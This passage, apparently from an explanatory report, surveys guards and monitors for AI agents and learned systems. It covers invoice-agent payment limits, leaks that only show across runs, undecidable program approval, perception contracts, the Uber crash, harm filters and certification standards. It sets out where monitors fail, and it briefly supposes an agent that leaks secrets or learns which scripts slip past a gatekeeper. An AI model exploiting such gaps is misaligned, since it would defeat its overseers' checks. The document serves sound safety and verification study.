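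People are also limited in how well they can check their own rules. A basic check is whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every rule set if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is at zero, because two such counters can imitate any computer. If the counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number, a program can always do the check. These simpler rules can still set spending caps and require identity checks before access, so a company has good reason to use only these.

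### Many small permitted payments

Suppose a dishonest supplier gets onto the company's register and sends 40 different invoices in one month, each for 4,900 euros. Every payment is below the 5,000-euro limit and goes to a registered account. An employee approves each invoice, and the agent pays none of them twice. The company loses 196,000 euros, an amount that nobody would have approved as a single payment. With a limit of L per payment, n payments can total up to n × L, and no rule limits n.

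*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of outcome a compositional authorization failure. Each action passes its own check, but together the actions break a policy for the whole task. This is consistent with the earlier result that monitors combine easily. Two monitors side by side enforce both of their requirements, but neither enforces a limit on the total unless someone gives it one.

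The guard can solve this by keeping a running total. If the company allows at most 20,000 euros a month to any one supplier, the guard lets through the first four invoices, which come to 19,600 euros, and blocks the fifth. The monthly limit is an ordinary safety property, because a particular payment would break it.

Pandey and colleagues compared two guards on an agent that shared calendar details under a limit on total disclosure. Without a guard, the agent, based on Qwen3-30B, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of the harmless runs. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

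A running total protects only against harms that someone has thought to count, and it has to count them in the right way. If the limit applies to each supplier, the fraudster can register ten suppliers and collect 19,600 euros through each, so the company again loses 196,000. A cap on all payments together would limit the loss but might also stop the agent from paying genuine invoices in a busy month. The guard also has to store the total between sessions, and if two agents have separate guards, a supplier can collect up to the limit from each.

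### When no single run is at fault

Keeping more records doesn't help enforce the rule that the supplier must not learn the company's bank balance. Pandey and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which an assistant scheduling a meeting may tell outsiders when its user is free, but the times it offers must not depend on why the user is busy at other times. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. Either offer would be proper by itself, but the user is free at the same times in both runs, so the hidden reason must have affected the offer.

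An assistant may be required to make the same disclosure in any two runs with the same permitted information. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm provably can't detect violations of this requirement. A single run always agrees with itself, so any run could have come from an assistant that complies, and flagging it would risk a false alarm.

The researchers also showed the two runs to nine language models, using ten scenarios with three repetitions each. When the models judged each run step by step, eight never blocked anything. The ninth blocked a step in 3 of the 30 cases, but also in 1 of 30 harmless cases. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and one flagged 17. None of the six published guard designs that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs this way.

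These results show a gap in what guards can detect, not that agents often leak information through it. The researchers found no leak in 80 test episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts the rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis mistakenly reported a leak because the program counted a word that happened to appear in different phrasing, although the assistant had offered the same times in both conditions. Anyone comparing runs must therefore first decide which differences matter.

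A company that wants to detect such leaks can accept false alarms, compare past runs in an audit, or compare runs while the system is operating. It could also prevent the leaks by never giving the agent the bank balance, but that may be impractical if the agent needs the balance for other work.

### Running extra copies

A guard can compare runs without looking inside the program, because it can run additional copies on different inputs. Ngo, Massacci and colleagues (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs*, worked out what this allows. For the secret bank balance, their method comes down to these steps:

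1. Give one copy of the agent the invoice and the real balance.
2. Give a second copy the same invoice, but remove the balance or replace it with a fixed value.
3. If both copies offer the supplier the same date, send it. If they differ, send the second copy's date.

Suppose the balance is low, and the first copy offers to pay in 60 days while the second offers 30. The supplier receives the 30-day offer. The second copy would have received the same input and made the same offer whatever the balance, so the supplier learns nothing about the company's cash. If the agent never uses the balance to choose a date, the two copies always agree and the guard changes nothing. The guard is therefore both sound and transparent, even though it uses no information about how the agent works.

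Ngo and colleagues prove that a guard that may run copies of a program but may not inspect it can enforce only requirements whose every violation shows up in a finite set of finite runs. The guard can enforce any such requirement if at least one program satisfies it and an algorithm can tell whether a given set of observations already rules out compliance.

The guard has to make its corrections consistently. Suppose a program must give opposite answers to the inputs 0 and 1, but it answers 0 to both. If the guard checks each answer by running a copy of the program on the other input, and changes the answer whenever the two match, it changes both answers to 1 and the requirement is still violated. Ngo and colleagues avoid this by putting all inputs in a fixed order and comparing each answer only with the corrected answers to earlier inputs. The guard then keeps the answer to input 0 and changes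 only the answer to input 1.

They also looked for a requirement that a guard could enforce by rewriting a program's code but not by treating the program as a black box, and they didn't find one. One may still exist, but the failed search suggests that the case for looking inside a component depends on gathering evidence about it, since inspection may add little to what a guard can enforce.

### What the copies cost and assume

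Protecting one level of secrets takes one extra copy of the program, which roughly doubles the computation in a simple case. Each further level adds at most one more copy. The general method needs far more computation because it may compare each sequence of inputs with every earlier sequence in the order. If every input is 0 or 1 and shorter sequences come first, a sequence of 20 inputs can have about two million earlier sequences.

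A guard can enforce some requirements in principle, but Ngo and colleagues found no efficient way to do it. One example is the requirement that a program holding a secret in several parts never reveal all of them, even across separate runs.

The theorem also assumes that the program is deterministic, always giving the same outputs for the same inputs, and that it answers every input in finite time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the invoice agent could offer different dates by chance, and the guard would then replace a harmless offer. The secret would still be safe, because the supplier always receives the same date that a copy that never saw the balance offered. Randomness is a bigger problem if the company only wants to detect leaks. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can determine, for every possible random agent,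 whether its disclosures depend on a secret. The company would have only statistical evidence.

Extra copies are also harder to use with agents that act on the world. If the agent pays an invoice, the second copy must not pay it again, so the guard has to intercept that copy's tool calls and return simulated replies from the bank. If those replies depend on the secret, they leak information about it to the second copy.

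### Approving a program before it runs

Some agents write programs as well as making tool calls. The invoice agent might write a script that processes a whole month of invoices. The company could read the script and decide whether to run it, or run it and check each payment.

Hamlen and colleagues observe that approval in advance can enforce only requirements for which an algorithm always gives a correct yes or no in finite time. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses a looser standard, under which a rulebook is checkable if every approval comes with a certificate that a machine can verify in finite time, even if the search for the certificate may go on forever. Even under this standard, no checkable rulebook approves every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

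For example, a script could go through the numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and make a forbidden payment if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The script is safe exactly when no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as an open problem. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the script would pass any test that a company could realistically run.

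A proof of the conjecture would settle the matter for this script but not for others. For any program Q, one can write a script that runs Q to the end and then makes a forbidden payment. The script is safe exactly when Q never finishes. If a rulebook could certify every safe script, anyone could find out whether Q finishes by running Q while searching for the script's certificate, because eventually either Q would finish or the certificate would turn up. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes, so no rulebook can certify every safe script.

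The theorem's result is different for violations. If a script makes a forbidden payment, someone who runs it will eventually see the payment, which proves the violation. But for the requirements that a program eventually answers every request and that its published output doesn't depend on a secret, no checkable rulebook can cover all the violations either.

A time limit makes these questions answerable, but a checker that is never wrong may need about as long as the program itself. Pérez-Acle proves this with a script that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the time limit, the script has time to make the prediction false.

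A guard that checks each payment avoids the problem. It can let the Goldbach script search indefinitely and block the payment if the script ever attempts it, which requires no number theory. For a rule of the form "never do this", checking each step is therefore much easier than approving the program. But a reviewer can establish in advance that a short script without loops will finish, which a guard can't do by watching it run. Approval also avoids stopping a script halfway, after it has paid some invoices but before it has updated the ledger.

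### A conservative list

The theorem rules out a perfect rulebook, but a company rarely needs one. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can use any checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other safe program. If the company only needs scripts that apply one fixed template to different invoices, it can verify the template once and reject everything else. Operating systems already use this approach. The eBPF verifier admits extensions to the system's core only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

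A crude list may reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested one that admits a program only if it contains no forbidden operation, even in code that never runs. In an exhaustive study of very small finite models, this list admitted no unsafe models, but it admitted just 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

The difficulties in the theorem seldom arise with ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. Longer testing therefore works well on programs that nobody designed to pass the test, but it gives much less assurance about an agent that has learned during training which scripts get past the gatekeeper.

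Applied to the invoice agent, these results give the following answers:

| Requirement | Kind | Can a guard enforce it from inputs and outputs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than €5,000 at once | Safety | Yes, by checking each payment |
| Never pay an invoice before its approval | Safety | Yes, with a record of earlier calls |
| Never pay one supplier more than €20,000 a month | Safety | Yes, with a running total that covers all sessions and agents |
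| Never email personal data to an unapproved address | Safety | Only if something can reliably recognise personal data |
| Pay every approved invoice within 30 days | Safety, but the guard can't stop the clock | No, unless the guard can make the payment itself |
| Eventually record every payment | Liveness | Only if the guard can hold each payment until the entry is ready |
| Eventually pay every approved invoice | Liveness | Not by blocking or delaying the agent's actions |
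| Never let the payment dates offered depend on the bank balance | Hyperproperty | Not by watching one run, but a second copy without the balance makes it possible |
| Never reveal all parts of a secret across separate runs | Hyperproperty | In principle, but with no known efficient method |
| Never run a script that could make a forbidden payment | Safety of a whole program | Not exactly, but a conservative list can exclude all such scripts, and a guard can block the payment itself |

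## Can a guard recognise a harmful output

A guard can stop the invoice agent from emailing personal data only if there is a way to identify which texts contain it. Similarly, "never hit a pedestrian" is a safety property, but a car's guard can't enforce it without information about where pedestrians are. A guard on a medical chatbot has access to the whole answer, but may still be unable to determine whether the advice would hurt the patient.

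### Guards that need no machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby split a world model into two parts. The local model describes the present situation, such as where the other cars are. The domain model describes how things behave, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers can often write the domain model by hand and verify the software that applies it. The local model is harder, because on a public road it normally comes from learned perception.

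A system is called assuredly guarded if its guard uses no machine learning, either to perceive or to act. One example is an unmanned aircraft that an AI system flies inside a geofence, a region of airspace considered safe for the aircraft. A conventional navigation system gives the guard the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft leaves the geofence. The guard on invoice payments also needs no machine learning, because the amount and the account are fields in a message.

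Designers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing the system's task. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus has to recognise pedestrians and cyclists on a shared road, but it needs no sophisticated perception on its own isolated track.

A system is unassuredly guarded if its guard relies on learned perception, which may miss a pedestrian.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The software then changed its classification of her again and again:

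| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
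| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified a woman walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

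A rule to brake for anything in the car's path would have saved the pedestrian if the software had located her correctly. Under the software's braking limits, a car travelling at 44 miles an hour needs about 41 metres to stop, so it could have started braking as late as two seconds before impact. But the software placed her outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop within those limits.

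The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but didn't brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres, so they made the software wait one second in any emergency while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. The operator had been looking down and glanced up only about a second before impact. By then the software couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limits, and it wasn't designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Uber later changed the software to brake in such cases and to keep an object's history when its class changes.

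### Emergency brakes and false alarms

The car had another guard, Volvo's built-in automatic emergency brake, which was off at the time. When Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, this brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these figures are a best case.

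Volvo and Uber had considered the two systems incompatible because both radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Engineers therefore have to design a backup guard and a new driving system together, rather than leave an existing guard running underneath.

Emergency brakes address only some types of accident, but Bloomfield and Rushby mention an argument in their favour. There are many ways to get into danger but only a few last-second responses, essentially braking or swerving, so the guard may not need to know how the danger arose. Emergency brakes don't prevent harms that involve no collision, such as the dozens of incidents San Francisco has reported in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

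A more sensitive brake catches more hazards but also raises more false alarms. If it detected a phantom obstacle once in 10,000 seconds of driving, it would stop the car about every three hours, and a sudden stop in traffic is itself dangerous. The driving system also has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brake. Uber's one-second delay made false alarms less disruptive, but it used up nearly all the time left after the software registered the real emergency.

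### Deriving a contract for perception

If a guard needs learned perception, engineers can work out from the rest of the system how accurate that perception has to be. Suppose a camera and a neural network read the level of the hot-water tank from a gauge, and the guard keeps the valve shut, or shuts it as soon as it is free to move, whenever the reading is above 90 litres. Opening the valve risks an overflow only if the tank holds more than 93 litres. To prevent overflows, it is therefore enough for the perception contract to require a reading above 90 whenever the true level is above 93. At 50 litres the reading can be wrong by 40 without any risk of an overflow, because the guard will get many more readings before the tank is nearly full.

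Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive such contracts automatically. In their case study, an aircraft steers itself along a taxiway, and a neural network estimates its position from camera images. The method leaves out the camera and the network and analyses everything else:

1. Check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if every estimate is correct. If it doesn't, the controller needs fixing first.
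2. Add an error state to the model of the controller and aircraft, which the model enters when the aircraft leaves the taxiway.
3. Work backwards from the error state and mark every situation in which no estimate could still prevent the error.
4. Put into the contract every sequence of estimates that avoids the marked situations.

This resembles calculating a shield's winning region, with the perception component in the controller's place. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the result is the weakest possible contract. The aircraft stays on the taxiway if the perception component meets the contract, and may leave it if the component doesn't. Developers can use the contract as a requirement when they train and test the network.

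Nobody can feasibly prove that the network meets the contract, because that would require a model of every image the camera might take. The contract also relates estimates to the aircraft's true position, which is unknown during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a stricter version that a monitor can check using only the estimates, though it may reject harmless sequences of them. They use the network's measured error rates to calculate how often the monitor would report a violation.

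### Correcting a wrong picture

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract to correct perception while a car is moving. Their contract, M, assigns a set of permitted outputs, M(x), to each true state x. It has to meet two conditions for every state in a chosen safe region:

- **Conformance:** in all the environments considered, the perception component's actual output is in M(x).
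- **Correctness:** whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, the system stays in the safe region.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies aircraft that land by camera, observes that this contract is close to the weakest one in the taxiing study.

A moving car's control program has no access to the car's true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. From an output y, they compute M⁻¹(y), the set of all states that could have produced it, and their program acts on the riskiest of these. Suppose the camera system reports 30 metres to the car ahead, and in fog that output could come from any distance between 18 and 35 metres. The car then brakes as if the distance were 18 metres.

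They tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather. The original system broke a safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction kept 33 of these safe, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suggest that the other 12 failed because the computed set didn't always contain the true state. A second neural network, trained to produce these sets, had only been shown to do so correctly with data. The method seems good for making a car safer, but the guard's trusted base still contains a learned component.

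Conformal prediction is one way to measure how far perception can be wrong. Engineers collect images for which they know the true state, measure the perception error on each, and find, for example, the error that 99% of the images don't exceed. The error on a new image will then stay within this bound about 99% of the time, provided the image comes from the same conditions. The 99% no longer applies if, say, the fog is thicker than in the sample. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) computes separate bounds for different regions of the state space, since perception may be more accurate in some than in others. It uses these bounds to verify the whole system, and its two case studies gave less conservative results than earlier methods. But with a camera that takes ten images a second, the error could still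 exceed a 99% bound 360 times an hour.

Zheng and colleagues would include such bounds in the contract and require the perception component to report when it can't identify something. The guard then needs a safe response to "unknown". Uber's software, for example, assumed that an unknown object would stay still. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a guard could instead surround every object with a generous safety margin without trying to identify it. They think it plausible that this simpler picture would be more trustworthy, but they say credible evidence for that would be hard to provide.

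### Outputs that are easier to check than to produce

Even a guard with all the relevant facts may be unable to judge an output. This is less of a problem when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Suppose a customer of the company sends one payment for several of its 40 open invoices without saying which. There are about 1.1 trillion possible selections. If the agent proposes one, a guard can add up those invoices and compare the total with the payment without knowing how the agent chose them.

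A wrong "no" is harder to catch, because if the agent reports that no selection matches the payment, the guard may have no quick way to confirm it. In 1989, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan described a way to check some answers of this type. Their program checker tests another program's answer on one particular input, and it can run that program on other inputs without seeing its code. The checker almost certainly accepts the answer if the program is always correct, and almost certainly rejects it if the answer is wrong.

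One of their checkers deals with graph isomorphism, the question of whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. If the program answers yes, the checker uses further questions to work out which nodes correspond and then compares the links. If the program answers no, the checker proceeds as follows:

1. Pick one of the two networks at random and shuffle the names of its nodes.
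2. Ask the program whether the shuffled network is identical to the first one.
3. Reject the original answer if the program's reply doesn't fit the network picked.

If the two networks differ, a correct program always passes. If they are identical, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's reply matches that choice only half the time. The program would pass 20 rounds in a row less than once in a million attempts.

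Other algorithms return a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose an algorithm returns 21 as the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. It can also return the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the right-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger. A guard can confirm this with a little arithmetic, without knowing anything about the algorithm.

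A formal proof is a certificate for a much wider range of claims. A proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people can understand it even if they can't follow the proof. In *Tether* (2026), a language model writes proofs about the rules for an AI agent, and the proof checker Lean checks them. The language model isn't part of the trusted base, because Lean rejects bad proofs.

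Not every output has a suitable checker. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an AI system may propose a design too original for the available tools, such as an asymmetric aeroplane that an aerodynamic simulator can't handle. For real-world strategies, there may be no reliable means of analysis.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker can't check whether a theorem states what people wanted to prove. The guard that adds up invoices has a smaller version of this problem. If each of the 40 invoices is below 5,000 euros, there are fewer than 20 million possible totals in whole cents, so on average about 55,000 selections share each total. The agent can propose a selection that adds up to the payment but contains the wrong invoices. Requiring the selection to match the payment captured only part of what the company wanted, and the customer also needs to confirm which invoices the payment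 covers.

Language models can help write formal statements. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a common procedure in which a model translates a plain-language requirement into a formal one, a verification tool reports any errors, and the model tries again until the tool accepts the result. The tool can find contradictions and counterexamples, but a translation that passes may still not mean what the requirement's author intended.

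In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects this problem to grow. As machines do more of the proving, the trusted base becomes mostly specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. The programme is funding tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Reviewing these is a better use of an auditor's time than reading long proofs, but the auditor still has to notice when a case is wrong.

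### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

When an output comes without a proof, a guard has to judge it directly. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this is sometimes infeasible for a filter that reads a prompt and a language model's answer and decides whether to block the answer. They show that for every language model there is a second model that takes about as long to run, and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This remains true even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

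The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computation. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but no proof that such puzzles exist. A filter counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size, which excludes filters that could break the cryptography. The filter also can't look up whether an output counts as harmful.

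This worst-case result shows that such a model and such a definition of harm exist, but gives no estimate of how often ordinary models produce harmful outputs that a filter can't recognise. Ball and colleagues accept that some of the models in their proofs are contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain let an attacker steal more than 60 million dollars.

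They also point out that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to determine. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine a guard that blocks payments above 5,000 euros. It matters for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee. Their example is a complex cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that a system's judgment can't be separated from its intelligence. This goes further than the theorem, which only rules out a filter that works for every model and every definition of harm. A guard can stay safe by refusing whatever it cannot verify, but it would then block the outputs of both models in the theorem, making the harmless one useless. The theorem also leaves open whether an inspector with access to the weights would do better.

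### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems in critical uses should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. In the strictest version, the guard doesn't have to recognise harm, because it accepts an output only with a proof that the output is safe. They call the approach Guaranteed Safe AI, and it has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
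- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe roads, weather, other vehicles and how people behave. The specification would be a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. The AI system can remain a black box, since the guarantee doesn't depend on how its developers built it.

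The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can understand to descriptions that experts have fully audited, or even ones derived from the laws of physics. The weakest verifiers run ad hoc tests, while the strongest prove a limit on the probability of failure. Specifications range from people's intuitions to a complete formal account of everything humans might want.

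Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that writing a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but the guarantee weakens with every step, and someone has to justify the value of ε.

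The proof also needs an accurate local model. If perception had placed the woman in Tempe in the next lane, a verifier could have correctly proved that, in its world model, the car would miss her.

Specifying harm may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use a measurable substitute, but a capable AI system that optimises against it may find outputs that satisfy the measure and still hurt someone. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help to draft and criticise specifications. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't provide a definition of harm.

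Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative and prefer layers of guards. They disagree less with Dalrymple and colleagues about narrow tasks, where both groups would put a verified check between the model and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that need no complicated specification, such as building a computer that provably blocks logins without the right credentials.

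### Progress since 2024

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run a programme based on these ideas since mid-2024. It originally planned to pay a team to train specialised AI for the work, but cancelled that part. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for building formal models and checking proofs.

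The programme has also changed its aims. It had hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on this was less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

There is good evidence that proofs help there. In an earlier American project, formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, ran on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks by testers. The labour of writing proofs was an obstacle to verifying larger systems, but AI can now reduce that labour. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

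A firewall is an easier case because it handles digital messages and its specification can define which ones may pass. One of the 2024 proposal's more ambitious examples is a home-help robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". To enforce that, a guard would need learned perception to find the people, a model of how they might move, and a definition of harm that covers everything the robot could do to them.

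## What certifiers accept in practice

Certifiers have to make decisions without a complete definition of harm. They already approve aircraft and chemical plants with parts that nobody can fully analyse, and some of their rules allow most of the safety claim to rest on a guard that bounds a part's outputs. These rules set strict requirements for the guard but differ in how much evidence they require about the part itself.

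### Aviation

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, comes closest to accepting a black box outright. Its 2021 edition describes how to keep a "complex function", such as a learned controller, within safe limits at runtime. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, examines what this requires for air taxis and drones.

The standard uses the Simplex layout, with a monitor, a switch and a backup called the recovery function. A bound on outputs is enough for the complex function, which Torens and colleagues assume was not built to any aerospace standard and produces output that can't be trusted.

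Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. The level determines how rigorously they must develop and check the software. Runtime assurance can lower the level for a complex function, but the monitor must then meet the level that the function would otherwise have required. If a wrong command could cause a fatal crash, the monitor has to meet level A.

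Certifying aircraft software usually means satisfying DO-178C, which requires a documented chain from plain-language requirements to detailed ones, then to source code and the program that runs on the aircraft. Torens and colleagues write the detailed requirements in RTLola, a formal language for monitors. A compiler turns them into source code, labels each piece with the requirement it implements, and calculates in advance how much memory the monitor will need. Engineers could instead have the compiler approved under a related standard, DO-330, which might reduce the total effort.

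One example is a system that warns of other aircraft and suggests how to avoid them. Airliners broadcast their positions, but a broadcast may be inaccurate or faked, so a monitor compares the broadcast position with a second sensor's reading at least every ten seconds. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude. If they don't, the monitor can restrict the system, for instance to vertical manoeuvres, or suppress its warnings. The design has no separate recovery function, because a pilot flying in good visibility can manage without the warnings.

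The example also shows why specifications written in a formal language still need reviewers. One requirement limits the error in the other aircraft's bearing to 0.8 degrees at ranges above 14 nautical miles. The published RTLola version reverses the condition and raises the alarm when the error is 0.8 degrees or less. A published line of the generated code also lacks some brackets, so it calculates the bearing error differently from the specification. These are illustrations in a research paper, not software for a real aircraft, but a reviewer who compared each step with the one before would catch both mistakes.

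Torens and colleagues cover only the monitor and leave the switch's decision logic to later work. They mention a design for reading runway signs in which a level C monitor supervises two different level D components. That design takes some credit for the components, since engineers must still meet level D requirements when developing them.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks for more evidence about learned components. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the model works on new data and stays stable when its inputs change slightly. EASA calls this learning assurance, and also asks for explanations that suit the people who use or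 investigate the system.

EASA accepts that applicants may be unable to learn enough about how a black-box component works. They can then reduce the remaining risk with measures such as monitoring or a backup system. These measures supplement evidence about the component but don't replace it. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn this work into formal specifications and guidance.

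### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and other standards adapt it to process plants, machinery and railways. Its 2010 edition separates the ordinary control system from the safety system that protects people when control fails. In a chemical plant, for example, a complicated controller may adjust a reactor's temperature for the best yield, while an independent trip cuts off the heat if the temperature exceeds a fixed limit.

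Engineers don't have to build the controller to the safety standard if it is separate from the safety system and independent of it, they consider all the dangerous failures they can reasonably foresee, and data support the failure rate they claim for it. They can't claim a rate below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years of continuous operation), however good the controller's record. If the controller fails no more often than that and the trip fails on at most one demand in 1,000, the reactor overheats at most about once in 100 million hours.

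A bound on outputs can therefore support most of the safety claim, with limited credit for the controller's record and no need to explain how the controller works. The standard is much stricter about AI inside the safety system, and it recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels.

Engineers needed more detailed guidance on where AI could go. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies each use of AI by how much influence it has on safety:

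| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with the same distinction between 1 and 2 |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough that it can't affect it |

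The hot-water tank's learned controller would probably be at level C, because poor commands make the guard act more often. A camera network that supplies the guard's water-level readings would be at A1.

The second classification sorts technology by how well engineers can analyse it. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, they know of no adequate set of methods. A small decision tree could be in Class I, while a large language model given open-ended tasks looks like Class III.

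Whether bounding outputs is enough depends on both classifications. At level D, even a Class III component needs no safety evidence of its own, but engineers have to prove the separation. At level A1, they need evidence about the component, but they have no accepted way to provide it for Class III. The report also describes using a supervision function to keep an AI component within safe limits, which is one way to move the component out of the safety function.

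TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC developed its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, to add requirements and worked examples, building on the same two classifications. Engineers still have to decide which class a model belongs to, and their decision depends on which analysis methods they consider adequate.

### The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

Air forces already use a guard that overrides a human pilot, a controller nobody can verify. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in 2014. It had attributed about a quarter of its F-16 losses, and three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground.

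Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts where the aircraft would go if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain and takes control only when the path is about to come closer to the ground than a set margin. It then performs the same manoeuvre it used for the prediction.

The trigger therefore depends on the last moment when recovery is still possible, not on altitude alone. A fighter can fly level at a few hundred feet without setting it off, while a steep dive may trigger it thousands of feet up. The designers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. They made the system wait until almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, and let the pilot cancel a recovery.

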